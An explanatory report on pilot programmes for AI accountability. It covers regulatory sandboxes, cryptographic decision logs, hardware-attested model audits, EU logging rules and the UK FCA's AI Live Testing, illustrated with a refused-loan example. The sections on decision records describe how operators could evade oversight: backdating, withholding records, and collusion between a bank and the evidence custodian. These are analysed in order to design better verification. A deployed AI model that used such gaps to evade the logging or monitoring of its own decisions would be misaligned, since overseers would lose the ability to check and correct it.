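# Pilot programmes for testing AI accountability and independent verification in live use

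## What these pilots are and what they are meant to find out

A pilot programme for AI accountability is a time-limited trial in which an AI system serves real users or handles real cases while someone outside the company that built it checks what it does. Financial regulators, medicines agencies and state governments have run such pilots. Some pilots test whether a particular product is fit for release. Others test a method of checking, or a rule that the authorities may later impose on everyone.

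Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, and the system refuses one. Months later the applicant complains, and the financial regulator asks which version of the software handled the application, what information it had about the applicant, whether a member of staff looked at the refusal before it went out, and whether anyone outside the bank had ever tested the system. Similar questions would arise if an AI system renewed a patient's prescription in error. A bank with good records can answer the regulator, but the regulator then has to trust the bank's claim that the records are complete and have not been altered.

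### Why tests and documents leave the question open

Developers test their systems before release, and many write long documents about the results. These tests are a useful measure of how often a model errs on a set of cases chosen in advance, but they do not establish whether the decision to refuse a particular applicant was sound.

*Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, says that a model can pass internal tests yet perform worse in the real world, and that the data a system meets in use may differ from the data on which its developer trained it. It gives no figures for how often this happens. It adds that generative systems can return different outputs for the same or similar inputs, so the regulator in the loan case may not be able to reproduce the refusal by running the application through the system again.

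Economists call the underlying problem an information asymmetry. The developer knows what data went into the model, which tests it failed and what has changed since, while the regulator knows only what the developer hands over. The developer also has some reason not to search thoroughly for faults, since part of the harm from a failure falls on borrowers, patients and other firms. Requiring more documentation is of limited help, because many public authorities employ mainly lawyers and generalists, who may struggle to tell a thorough test report from a superficial one. In a pilot, the regulator or someone acting for it can observe the system in use and compare the results with what the developer wrote.

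### Testing, guidance and relief

Many of these pilots are called regulatory sandboxes, a term that began in UK finance in 2015 and now covers a wide range of schemes. Broadly, a regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product, offers guidance and sometimes grants relief from particular rules. This relief is a temporary waiver, a promise not to enforce the rules or a reduced penalty.

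Official definitions of a regulatory sandbox differ on whether relief from regulation is essential. The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, says that businesses test products with real consumers "under relaxed regulatory conditions". The definition in the European Union's AI Act, which Marcelin (2026) quotes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, does not include relief. It requires a competent authority, an agreed plan, a time limit and supervision, and it permits tests in real-world conditions "where appropriate".

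A sandbox may offer a place to test, legal guidance or relief from rules, and it can offer one of these without the others. The sandbox run by the CNIL, France's data protection authority, offers guidance. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence and public services* (2025) describes it as personalised support for organisations that want advice on an innovative project. The CNIL avoids the word "regulatory" because European data protection law gives it no power to lift legal constraints. France Travail, the public employment service, took part with a generative AI tool for jobseekers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the CNIL's recommendations afterwards included standard prompts that steer users towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filters for terms that relate to sensitive data.

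Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox focuses mainly on testing. It brings together model developers, companies that deploy applications and outside testers to work on common evaluation methods. In *Global AI Sandboxes*, an overview for an association of privacy professionals, Sentinella and Casovan (2025) class the programme as an "innovation sandbox", meaning that the government gives participants financial or material support. They use "regulatory sandbox" only for schemes in which participants can apply for relief.

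Utah has such a scheme. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which can mean exemptions from state law, capped fines, or a "cure period" in which the company may fix a breach. During this period the company runs its pilot and receives feedback from regulators, academics and others, so the scheme combines all three functions.

Many sandboxes don't include live testing, which means testing an AI system on real users or real cases, under limits and supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, runs one service for early experiments and another for live testing. The first, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms computing power and synthetic data. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* reserve the second, AI Live Testing, for firms that are ready to use a system with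 real customers. The FCA may grant a waiver in AI Live Testing "where appropriate", but a firm can complete the programme without one.

Live testing is also different from assurance, the wider work of testing, auditing and certifying that gives others grounds to trust a system. Third-party verification is the part of assurance in which a body that neither built nor deployed the system checks it against stated criteria. The FCA excludes auditing and technical certification from AI Live Testing, so a firm that completes the programme has received expert support during its launch but no certificate. The OECD likewise notes that sandboxes in general do not guarantee a licence to operate. Investors and customers may still treat participation as an endorsement. The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks these programmes, reports in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) that taking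 part has begun to work almost as a "badge of honor".

### How many there are

The Datasphere Initiative counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries as of July 2026, with 17 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom. It classes 49 as regulatory, 23 as operational and 18 as a mix of the two. Operational sandboxes supply data, software or infrastructure for technical tests. Only seven of the 90 span more than one country.

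The count is broad and includes programmes where AI is one technology among several, such as Japan's general regulatory sandbox, which also admits blockchain and robotics projects. It also includes some programmes that do not call themselves sandboxes. The oldest entry, from 2015, is a cloud computing platform of the US Food and Drug Administration.

The Initiative counted 31 programmes in early 2025 and now lists 90. Most of the increase must come from a wider search, because 69 of the 90 date from 2024 or before and 21 have opened since. Dialogue with an authority can be enough for a programme to be classified as "regulatory", even if nobody has examined a working system. The number of programmes in which an outsider checks an AI system in live use is therefore smaller than 90, but the total does not show how much smaller.

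### Who does what

In the loan example, the bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system in the pilot. It may have bought the system from a separate developer, in which case neither company has all the information. The regulator admits the operator, sets the limits and can stop the trial. The verifier is the person or organisation that carries out third-party verification.

Real programmes do not always fit these roles neatly. In the FCA's scheme, the firm carries out the live tests and the findings then go to a joint assessment. The FCA has hired a consultancy, Advai, for technical expertise. FCA publicity describes Advai's business as providing "independent technical evidence". Advai is independent of the firms under test, but it works for the regulator, using FCA laptops and under confidentiality agreements. This makes it closer to a technical adviser than to a verifier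 whose conclusions a bank's customers could read.

An evaluator also has to judge whether the pilot itself met its aims, at what cost, and whether its data could support its conclusions. For large or complex sandboxes, the OECD sees value in commissioning an independent evaluator, such as a university, a consultancy or a non-governmental organisation. Regulators have often done the evaluation themselves. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a law professor's review of the model's first ten years, traces the earliest "report card" to 2017, when the FCA assessed its own sandbox and found it a success. The FCA also plans to write the evaluation of AI Live Testing. Outsiders have little means of knowing whether a regulator has fairly judged a programme on which it has staked its reputation.

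The OECD notes that the people a system affects can take part as users or consumers only if they consent. Consent means little unless a person who declines can get the same service another way. For a loan applicant, that would mean a human underwriter. The people affected also rarely have a say in the design. In its report on the value of sandboxes to business, the Datasphere Initiative concedes that the programmes have largely been between companies and governments, and that neither can stand in for the communities most affected.

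### What a verifier can examine

A verifier can check a bank's AI by testing the model alone, for example by running thousands of old customer applications through it and counting the errors. This would miss a fault in the surrounding software, such as a feed that supplies last year's income figures. To catch that fault, the verifier has to test the whole system as customers use it. The FCA takes this wider view. It treats an AI system as the model together with its deployment context, risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation methods, and input and output controls.

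A system with a low error rate still makes errors, and the applicant in the example cares about one refusal. Checking a single decision requires a decision record, which stores the input, the model version, the output, any human action and the time. It also requires a way, usually cryptographic, to show that nobody altered the record later. Without both, the verifier can describe how the system tends to behave but cannot say with confidence what it did in a particular case.

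A verifier may also examine the organisation's procedures without examining the software. It may check who can overrule the system, who is alerted when refusals suddenly rise, and whether that person has the authority to switch it off. Sound procedures make errors easier to find and correct, but a well-run bank can still operate a poor model. A clean result on any of these objects provides little evidence about the rest, so a report of a successful check is hard to interpret without knowing what the verifier examined.

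### Two tests of a pilot

Whether a pilot produced accountability depends mainly on whether an outsider could check what the system did and whether the checking produced evidence that changed a decision.

An outsider here means someone who need not take the operator's word. A regulator that reads the operator's monthly summary has some oversight, but it cannot tell whether the summary left something out. The decision that a pilot informs might be to release, redesign or withdraw a product, or to rewrite official guidance or a law. A pilot that confirms the original plan can still have been worth running, provided that a bad result would have led to a different decision. The OECD advises that, before a trial starts, the regulator should be confident that the test as designed will allow it to choose among the possible outcomes: refusing the product, approving it under existing rules, or approving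 it on condition that the product or the rules change.

### Trying out a rule, and getting round one

A regulator may pilot a rule as well as a product. While a technology is new, a legislature can shape it easily but knows little about its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms and customers have built around the technology and it is hard to change. A trial can reveal some of the effects before then. The OECD calls a sandbox that tests rules in this way "regulator-driven". The authority wants to compare an alternative rule, or a different way of enforcing one, with current practice, and invites businesses to take part.

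Pilots sometimes lead to new rules. In 2004, well before the term "sandbox" came into use, the Philippine central bank let two telecommunications companies offer mobile money under close watch. It had no rules for mobile money at the time and issued formal guidelines five years later. Utah moved faster, passing a law on mental health chatbots after its AI office spent its first months on mental health. The OECD reports, however, that sandboxes rarely lead straight to new regulation and that any changes are usually to guidance and advice.

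The main worry is that a pilot becomes a way round the rules. Allen argues that sandboxes suspend protections for the public in return for benefits that go first to the participating firms. In the research she reviews, firms in the UK's finance sandbox found it easier to raise capital, but the economists who did the work say it does not show that customers were better off. She also doubts how much can be learned from sandboxes. The sample is skewed because firms volunteer and regulators choose among them, and an agency that has picked a firm may become its "cheerleader".

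Defenders reply that a supervised trial exposes risks while few people are subject to them, and that waivers come with substitute safeguards. Allen's objection is strongest where the state lifts a rule that protects the people in the trial. It is much weaker against the CNIL's sandbox, which lifts no rules, although that programme also has volunteer participants and a regulator who works closely with them. Allen also cites a 2019 report for the United Nations and Cambridge University, which found that regulators could resolve most questions from finance sandboxes without any live test. That finding may not apply well to AI. Many of the questions in finance were about which rules applied, and a lawyer can answer those without a trial, but finding out how a system behaves with real customers requires observing it in use.

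Her most troubling example is a study by the law professor Douglas Sarro, which found that Canadian securities regulators kept supervising crypto trading platforms with their sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or when the harm to customers was serious enough to draw public attention.

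## How an AI decision can be recorded so that outsiders can check it

When the regulator asks about the refused loan, the bank will normally turn to its ordinary logs, which are files or database tables that its own staff can edit. Regulators and courts routinely accept such records, and they are good enough for most complaints, but they are least reliable when the bank has a reason to change them. A verifiable decision record adds a way for outsiders to detect later changes. It uses well-established cryptography, most of which predates the current interest in AI.

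### What the record has to contain

The record should let a stranger reconstruct one decision. For the refused loan it would hold roughly the following.

| Field | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Identity | A record number, and the names of the bank and the screening system |
| Input | The application form and anything the system fetched, such as a credit file |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the cut-off score for refusal |
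| Output | The score, the refusal and the reasons the bank gave |
| Human action | Who reviewed the refusal, what that person saw and whether anything changed |
| Rules in force | The lending policy that applied that day |
| Time | When the system decided and when the bank stored the record |
| Outside references | The application number and, for an approved loan, the payment reference |

Logs most often lack detail about what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and times miss many serious failures because these failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, a log entry showing that a staff member approved a refusal at 10:14 does not show whether that person opened the file.

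The recorded model version can also be wrong. If the bank updates the model but forgets to update the label, every later record will list the wrong version. A fingerprint of the model file, which the first cryptographic tool produces, is safer than a label.

### From a single hash to a published root

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A regulator that holds the hash of a record can therefore tell whether a bank later hands over the same record.

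Suppose the bank makes eight loan decisions and hashes each record, giving H1 to H8. If it only keeps a list of these hashes, it can delete a record and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous link in each new one. The third link, C3, is the hash of H3 and C2 combined, C4 is the hash of H4 and C3 combined, and so on to C8. If the bank alters the record of decision 3, H3 changes and so do all the links from C3 to C8. Anyone who kept a copy of the old C8 will see that something has changed.

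The bank also signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. The signature prevents others from forging records in the bank's name and makes it hard for the bank to disown a record. It does not stop the bank from changing its own past records, because the bank holds the key and can sign the new versions.

To get a trusted timestamp, the bank sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the loan application. Its signature shows that the record existed by the stamped time.

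Long chains are slow to check. To test decision 3 against C8, a verifier needs C2 and the five hashes from H4 to H8. For an early record in a chain of a million, the verifier would need almost a million values. A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, remains.

| Level of the tree | Hashes | What changes if the bank alters decision 3 |
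|---|---|---|
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H3 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H34 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H1234 |
| Root | H12345678 | H12345678 |

Changing any one record changes four of the fifteen hashes, including the root. To prove that decision 3 belongs to the tree, the bank provides the record and three sibling hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The verifier hashes the record to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines H34 with H12 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get the root. If the result matches the root on file, the record was in the tree. The verifier learns nothing readable about the other seven applicants. Each doubling of the log adds one sibling hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

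All of this depends on the verifier having the right root. A bank that keeps the only copy of the root can alter a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. To prevent this, the bank can publish the root somewhere it cannot edit. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, calls this external anchoring and suggests public blockchains, timestamping services or the public logs that already record website security certificates. Publication also stops the bank from showing the regulator one root and its auditor another.

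Kamimura lets each industry choose how often to publish the root, for example hourly or daily. With daily publication, the bank could still alter a morning record until the root is published that evening, unless someone else had already received the record's hash.

### Unaltered, timely, complete and true

These steps give strong evidence that nobody has altered a record since the bank published the root, but weaker evidence of when the bank made the record. A timestamp on Friday shows that the record existed by then, but the bank might have written it that afternoon about a decision it took on Monday. Frequent timestamps narrow the gap, and requiring the bank to lodge each record within minutes narrows it further.

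The proposals tend to overstate how well cryptography can show that a log is complete. Kamimura writes that auditors can prove they have received every record, using Merkle proofs and consecutive record numbers. A Merkle tree allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log in the same order, with new records only at the end. This can expose a bank that deletes a record after logging it, but it can't reveal a decision that the bank never logged. Consecutive numbers don't help either, because if the software skips the fifth decision, the next one becomes record number 5 and no gap appears.

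Outsiders can find missing records by comparing the log with a count from an independent source. Suppose a bank's log shows 412 approved loans in March, but the company that handles its payments made 415 loan payments. Three approvals are missing from the log, and the payment references identify them. The comparison works because the payment company has its own reasons to count correctly and does not take its figures from the bank's log.

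Missing records of refusals are harder to detect, since a refused applicant receives no payment that can be matched to a record. The regulator would need a count of applications, perhaps from a credit bureau that logs every enquiry the bank makes. The bank could also give each applicant a receipt containing the hash of the record. Applicants could then demand proof that the record is in the published tree, or complain if they never got a receipt. Both methods work better if the regulator arranges them before the pilot starts.

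A complete and unaltered log may still be false. If the bank's income feed is out of date, the log will record the wrong figures. Staff can mark a decision as reviewed without reviewing it. To test whether a record is true, a verifier has to compare it with something outside the log, such as the applicant's payslips, an interview with the reviewer or a fresh run of the same model. The hash helps in one way, by stopping the bank from changing the record once the questions begin.

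### Two draft designs

Several people are trying to turn these tools into a common format for AI decisions. Much of the work is happening around the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. One of its working groups designed SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, and an independent service adds it to a log that only grows and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who later relies on the statement can check the receipt. The group designed SCITT with software supply chains in mind, where a statement might list the components of a program.

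Kamimura's framework applies this design to AI decisions in three layers. The integrity layer contains the hashes, chains, Merkle roots and external anchors. The provenance layer records which system made the decision, the data and settings it used, and the result. The accountability layer sets out which organisation is responsible for each part of a decision and packages the evidence for auditors. The framework leaves file formats to "profiles" for particular industries, and the only one it refers to so far is the VeritasChain Protocol for algorithmic trading. It does not cover whether a decision was correct or fair.

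Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, is far more specific. The profile covers AI agents, meaning systems that act on someone's behalf, and requires one record for every action that moves money, changes a contract, touches regulated data or materially affects a person's rights. Credit decisions are on the list. For the loan refusal, the steps would run as follows:

1. The bank's software captures the decision and replaces personal data with a marker, keeping a hash of the original value.
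2. The bank signs the record and sends it to an "evidence custodian", an independent company that maintains the log.
3. The custodian checks the signature, the record number and the link to the previous record. It rejects anything that the bank says it captured more than 300 seconds earlier.
4. The custodian adds the record to the log and returns a signed receipt.

An auditor checking a record a year later needs only that record, the previous link in the chain and the bank's public key. The auditor recomputes the hash of the contents and then the link, checks the signature, confirms that the record number follows the previous one, and rejects the record if any of these checks fails.

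The 300-second rule is useful but limited, because the bank supplies the capture time and could hold a record back for a week, then state a false time. Emirdag also says that a gap in the numbering would reveal suppressed records even after an attack on the capture software. This is true only if the software assigned a number before the attack. The profile requires a list of outside references, such as payment references, which an auditor can use for the comparison of counts described earlier, but the list may be empty. The profile has no dedicated field for a human reviewer's action.

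Its largest weakness is collusion. If the bank and the custodian work together, they can invent, drop or change records, and nobody who relies only on the custodian's receipts will notice. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system. Kamimura's external anchoring partly addresses this, because once a root is on a public record, the two companies can no longer rewrite what came before. They could still agree on a false record before publishing the root.

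Neither design is an adopted standard. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, submitted without the endorsement of an IETF working group, and such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Emirdag's expired on 15 October 2026, and Kamimura's runs until 22 January 2027. Competing proposals include another Internet-Draft, for an "Agent Action Capsule", which covers actions that were stopped as well as those that went ahead, and *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), which proposes a common format for signed records of agent conversations.

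The authors have an interest in seeing their proposals adopted. Emirdag also wrote the underlying format. The *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) states that anyone may use the format freely, but that the custody infrastructure of VERIDIC, the company behind it, "remains proprietary". A rule requiring independent custody would create a market for VERIDIC. Kamimura works for the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which describes itself as non-profit but runs a certification scheme for its own protocol.

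The little evidence of real use comes from VeritasChain's press releases about its trading protocol. In November 2025 the VeritasChain Standards Organization (2025) announced three pilot integrations under non-disclosure agreements, including one with a brokerage. In December it reported its first completed integration, in a test setting described as a "controlled, production-like evaluation environment". On 31 December, *VeritasChain Releases VCP v1.1 Reflecting IETF Feedback and Early Adopter Deployments* (2025) referred to organisations, again unnamed, that had deployed the protocol in real trading. VeritasChain also published an open-source evidence pack for the trading platform MetaTrader 5 that day, so outsiders can at least examine the code. There is no public sign that a regulator has used either design to settle a question about a decision.

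### Proving which model ran

Even a well-kept log cannot prove that the model it names made the decision, so the regulator has to trust the bank. Hardware can supply some of the proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran while keeping the data hidden. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded into the protected area and signs it with a key designed to be impossible to extract. Outsiders check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

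*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that uses such hardware to test AI models. It addresses the common case where the developer will not hand over the model, and the auditor will not reveal the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and sends them into the protected area. The auditor does the same with the test code and data. The protected area runs the test and releases a single score, with a signed statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. The statement then goes into a public log.

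A customer can then send a question to the model inside the protected area. The hardware stops the process if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the question and the answer. If the bank used this method, its decision records would let outsiders check the model version without relying on the bank's word.

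The team ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into memory. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The rates of toxic output were 2.4% and 2.6%.

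Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but their own prices suggest a ratio of about 48. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, cost $5.80 in the protected area and $0.12 on the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the same work on an ordinary processor without the protection, which was $2.61. At 1.84 tokens a second, the prototype would need about 15 hours for 100,000 tokens, compared with roughly eight minutes on the GPU. The team expects GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

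The signed statement proves only that a particular model obtained a particular score on a particular test. The test may be a poor one, and a model with a high score may still treat borrowers unfairly. The statement also doesn't cover the rest of the bank's software, including the income feed. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with proof that the compressed model was derived from the full one. The gap in their knowledge scores suggests that the two may behave differently.

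Everyone involved must also trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of protected hardware. Running the audit on equipment from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the model or the test data, since breaking into one system would be enough.

### What European law requires

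Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and those that help the provider and the company using the system to monitor it. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, has a fixed minimum list of what to log. For each use, the log must record the start and end times, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

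For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record and leaves this to the provider's risk assessment, according to the appliedAI Institute's compliance guide *Record Keeping*. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Companies that use the systems face the same minimum. An applicant who complains in the seventh month could find that the log has been deleted, although banks often have to keep records longer under financial rules.

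Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures or any other cryptographic protection. Kamimura's draft wrongly lists "tamper-evident storage" among Article 12's requirements and wrongly gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which they apply. *The EU AI Act Doesn't Mandate Cryptographic Logs*, an article from Kamimura's own organisation, gets the first point right and argues that firms will want such logs anyway because ordinary ones can be challenged in an investigation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a tool for signing logs, goes further and claims that a log has no evidentiary value if someone could have altered it unnoticed. That is too strong, because investigators can also test an ordinary log against backups, emails and other companies' records.

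Amendments in 2026 delayed the logging duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were missing. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

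The standard on logging is still a draft. The version that CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) put out for comment in May has a clause on log protection and privacy, so some form of protection may become the normal way to comply. This draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technical association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard as requiring controls over who can read, write or delete logs, with no fixed format. Such controls protect a log from intruders and junior staff but offer an outsider little protection against the operator itself.

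### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

A log that nobody can alter can conflict with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. There are exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law, but a bank cannot assume that every field in every record will be exempt. If the loan application itself were on a public blockchain, the bank could never comply with a valid erasure request.

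The usual remedy is to publish only hashes. The bank keeps the application in an ordinary database and puts its hash in the permanent log. When the applicant validly requests deletion, the bank deletes the application but leaves the hash, so the rest of the tree can still be verified. Kamimura also describes a variant in which the bank encrypts each person's data under a separate key and destroys the key on request, which makes every remaining copy unreadable, including those in old backups.

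A bare hash can still reveal the data behind it. A date of birth has only tens of thousands of plausible values, so anyone with a computer can hash them all and find the match. Emirdag's profile is vulnerable to this because it keeps a plain SHA-256 hash of each redacted value. The bank can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the data before hashing and deleting that number along with the data. Neither draft settles whether a hash of personal data is itself legally personal data, and it is safer to publish only the root and keep the individual hashes under access control. Even then, as Emirdag points out, anyone who can see the times and numbers of the records can work out how busy a system is.

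Once the bank has deleted the application, a verifier can still confirm that record 3 existed and when the bank logged it, but can no longer check what the system decided or why. If a pilot's organisers expect complaints months after a decision, they need to decide how long the bank will keep the underlying data and tell applicants before they take part.

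## The UK financial regulator's sandbox and its AI Live Testing

The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016 to let new financial companies first try a product on a limited number of customers. A company needed the FCA's authorisation before it could serve any customers, and getting authorised took time and money. Investors were often unwilling to pay for this until the company could show that customers wanted the product.

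### How the 2016 sandbox worked

Applicants had to meet five criteria. The product had to fall within UK financial services, differ from products already on sale and offer a clear benefit to consumers. The firm had to be ready to test, and it had to need the sandbox, which ruled out firms that could launch under the existing rules. For the first group, 69 firms applied, 24 met the criteria and 18 were ready to begin. Tests usually ran for three to six months. The FCA admitted firms in groups until 2021, when it began taking applications at any time.

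The FCA had four main tools:

- restricted authorisation, which let a firm carry out a regulated activity only within the test
- individual guidance on how the FCA's rules applied to the product
- a waiver or modification of one of the FCA's own rules
- a letter promising no enforcement action as long as the firm kept to the agreed terms.

None of these could lift an Act of Parliament, and the letter did not stop a customer from suing.

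The FCA agreed safeguards with each firm, such as a cap on customer numbers, a clear warning that the product was on trial, a plan for winding the test down and compensation if it went wrong. The head of an identity verification company, quoted in Hodge's *AI and regulatory sandboxes* (International Bar Association, 2026), said sandbox terms like these are often stricter than normal market rules. Firms that tested automated investment advice also had qualified advisers check the software's recommendations. The scheme had no regular role for an outside verifier, so customers depended on the firm and the FCA's staff.

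Many other countries copied the model, and the FCA helped found a global network through which regulators have tried running joint trials. Hodge says the UK sandbox has supported more than 800 companies.

### What the funding studies measured

The FCA's own review in 2017 found that at least 40% of the companies that completed testing in the first group received investment during or after their tests. This figure has no comparison group, and some of these companies would have raised money without a sandbox, as young technology companies often do.

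The best evidence comes from *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Because firms entered the UK sandbox at different times, the paper could compare each firm's fundraising before and after entry with that of firms that never entered or had not yet entered. Entry increased the amount of capital firms raised by about 15% and their probability of raising any by about 50%. The effect was stronger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. The later journal version also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

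Critics reply that selection and publicity explain part of this. The FCA chose firms it considered innovative and ready, and investors look for the same qualities. The comparison with later entrants partly addresses this objection, because those firms also eventually passed the FCA's selection. It addresses timing less well, since a company may apply just when it is about to grow. The effect of publicity is even harder to isolate. The FCA names the firms it admits, and investors may read admission as a sign of quality, so a firm can benefit before any customer has used its product.

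The study for the Bank for International Settlements and its later version provide quantitative evidence that sandbox firms are more likely to survive than similar firms, but no such evidence on revenue. Daniela Birnbauer, an Austrian lawyer whom Hodge interviewed, is therefore too sceptical when she says there is no public quantitative evidence anywhere that sandbox firms do better in revenue, survival or growth. She also says Austrian law forbids firms to advertise participation as a "seal of approval", which would limit the publicity effect.

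None of these results measures whether customers were safe. Investors care about what a company is likely to earn, and a lender can earn more by overcharging confused borrowers. A company can also survive for years before anyone discovers a fault in its product. To measure safety, researchers would need figures on complaints, wrongful refusals, losses and compensation, ideally alongside the same figures for similar customers of firms outside the sandbox. Small tests make this difficult, because if 300 customers use a product and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100.

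### The proposal for AI Live Testing

By 2025 the FCA was concerned that many firms had built AI prototypes for customers and then hesitated to release them. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026), an article by the head of the FCA's advanced analytics unit, calls this "POC paralysis", after "proof of concept", the industry's term for a working prototype. In a survey the FCA had published with the Bank of England, 75% of 118 firms were already using AI, but mostly for internal purposes. The FCA had also promised the Prime Minister that it would rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI, so firms had to work out how general rules applied to systems that the drafters had not had in mind.

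The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing*, published in April 2025, offered to help firms with that task while their systems were in use. It also listed questions the FCA wanted answered: how a firm should show that a model is robust, whether a firm may still use a model if nobody can explain its output, how much bias is too much for a given use, and what happens to vulnerable customers.

The paper gives an example similar to the refused loan, in which a lender has built or bought a model that decides who gets credit. The lender and the FCA might agree to track approval rates, interest rates and loan terms for different demographic groups and regions. They might also track lending to small businesses, and defaults in good and bad economic times. To limit harm, the lender could cap the number of loans, add human reviewers and set up a "stop button" procedure.

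Some of these measures need more time than the trial allows. The FCA expected each group to test for about six months, and many borrowers who eventually default will not have done so by then. A six-month trial is also very unlikely to include both an economic upturn and a downturn. The lender could add historical data, as the paper suggests, but it would then rely partly on the kind of testing that live use was supposed to improve on. Capping the number of loans protects customers but also reduces the amount of evidence the trial can produce.

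The paper also suggests that firms keep an audit history of model versions and document how the system reaches individual decisions. Both would help the regulator investigate a refused loan. However, the programme's later terms of reference do not require decision records or mention any way to show that a record is unaltered.

### What the 67 responses said

The FCA received 67 responses, 15 from firms it regulates and 52 from other organisations, such as consultancies, AI companies, trade associations and universities. *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports strong support, which is unsurprising because many respondents sell AI or advice about it. The FCA says civil society groups also responded, but none of the 34 respondents that agreed to be named is a consumer organisation.

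Almost all respondents said that the variability of AI outputs makes it hard to decide how much testing is enough. Some asked whether 90% accuracy is sufficient or a firm needs 95%, and whether a model should match a human or clearly beat one. Others said that suppliers of bought-in models may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and may update a model without telling the bank.

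Several respondents complained about the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of a firm. Executives can defend a decision by showing that they took "reasonable steps", but respondents said nobody knew what those steps were for AI, so managers preferred to wait.

Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from its ordinary supervision, and a few asked for a "safe harbour", meaning lenient treatment for firms that disclosed failures. This is sensible in one respect, because a bank that fears punishment for every error will report fewer errors. But leniency might leave customers harmed by a faulty system worse off unless the FCA makes compensation a condition. Other respondents suggested that firms submit anonymised performance data to a repository monitored by the FCA. This would give outsiders considerably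 more information than the case studies of successes that respondents also repeatedly requested.

### Getting in, and the three phases

The programme is for firms that plan to deploy within a few months. Under the terms of reference, a panel of FCA staff picks firms that have a working prototype, have identified its risks and can show how they would test it live. If the use requires authorisation, the firm should normally have it already, so AI Live Testing solves a different problem from the 2016 sandbox. Firms at an earlier stage can use the synthetic data in the Supercharged Sandbox, which extends the FCA's older Digital Sandbox. That service can help a firm find out whether an idea works, but synthetic data does not show whether real customers would complain, misunderstand instructions or fall behind on loans.

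The FCA loosened the entry conditions somewhat between the proposal and the terms of reference. In April 2025 applicants had to demonstrate "effective pre-deployment testing", but by January 2026 the FCA was asking for "some pre-deployment testing". The change may reflect how few firms knew what effective testing would look like, and the FCA does review a firm's earlier tests after admitting it.

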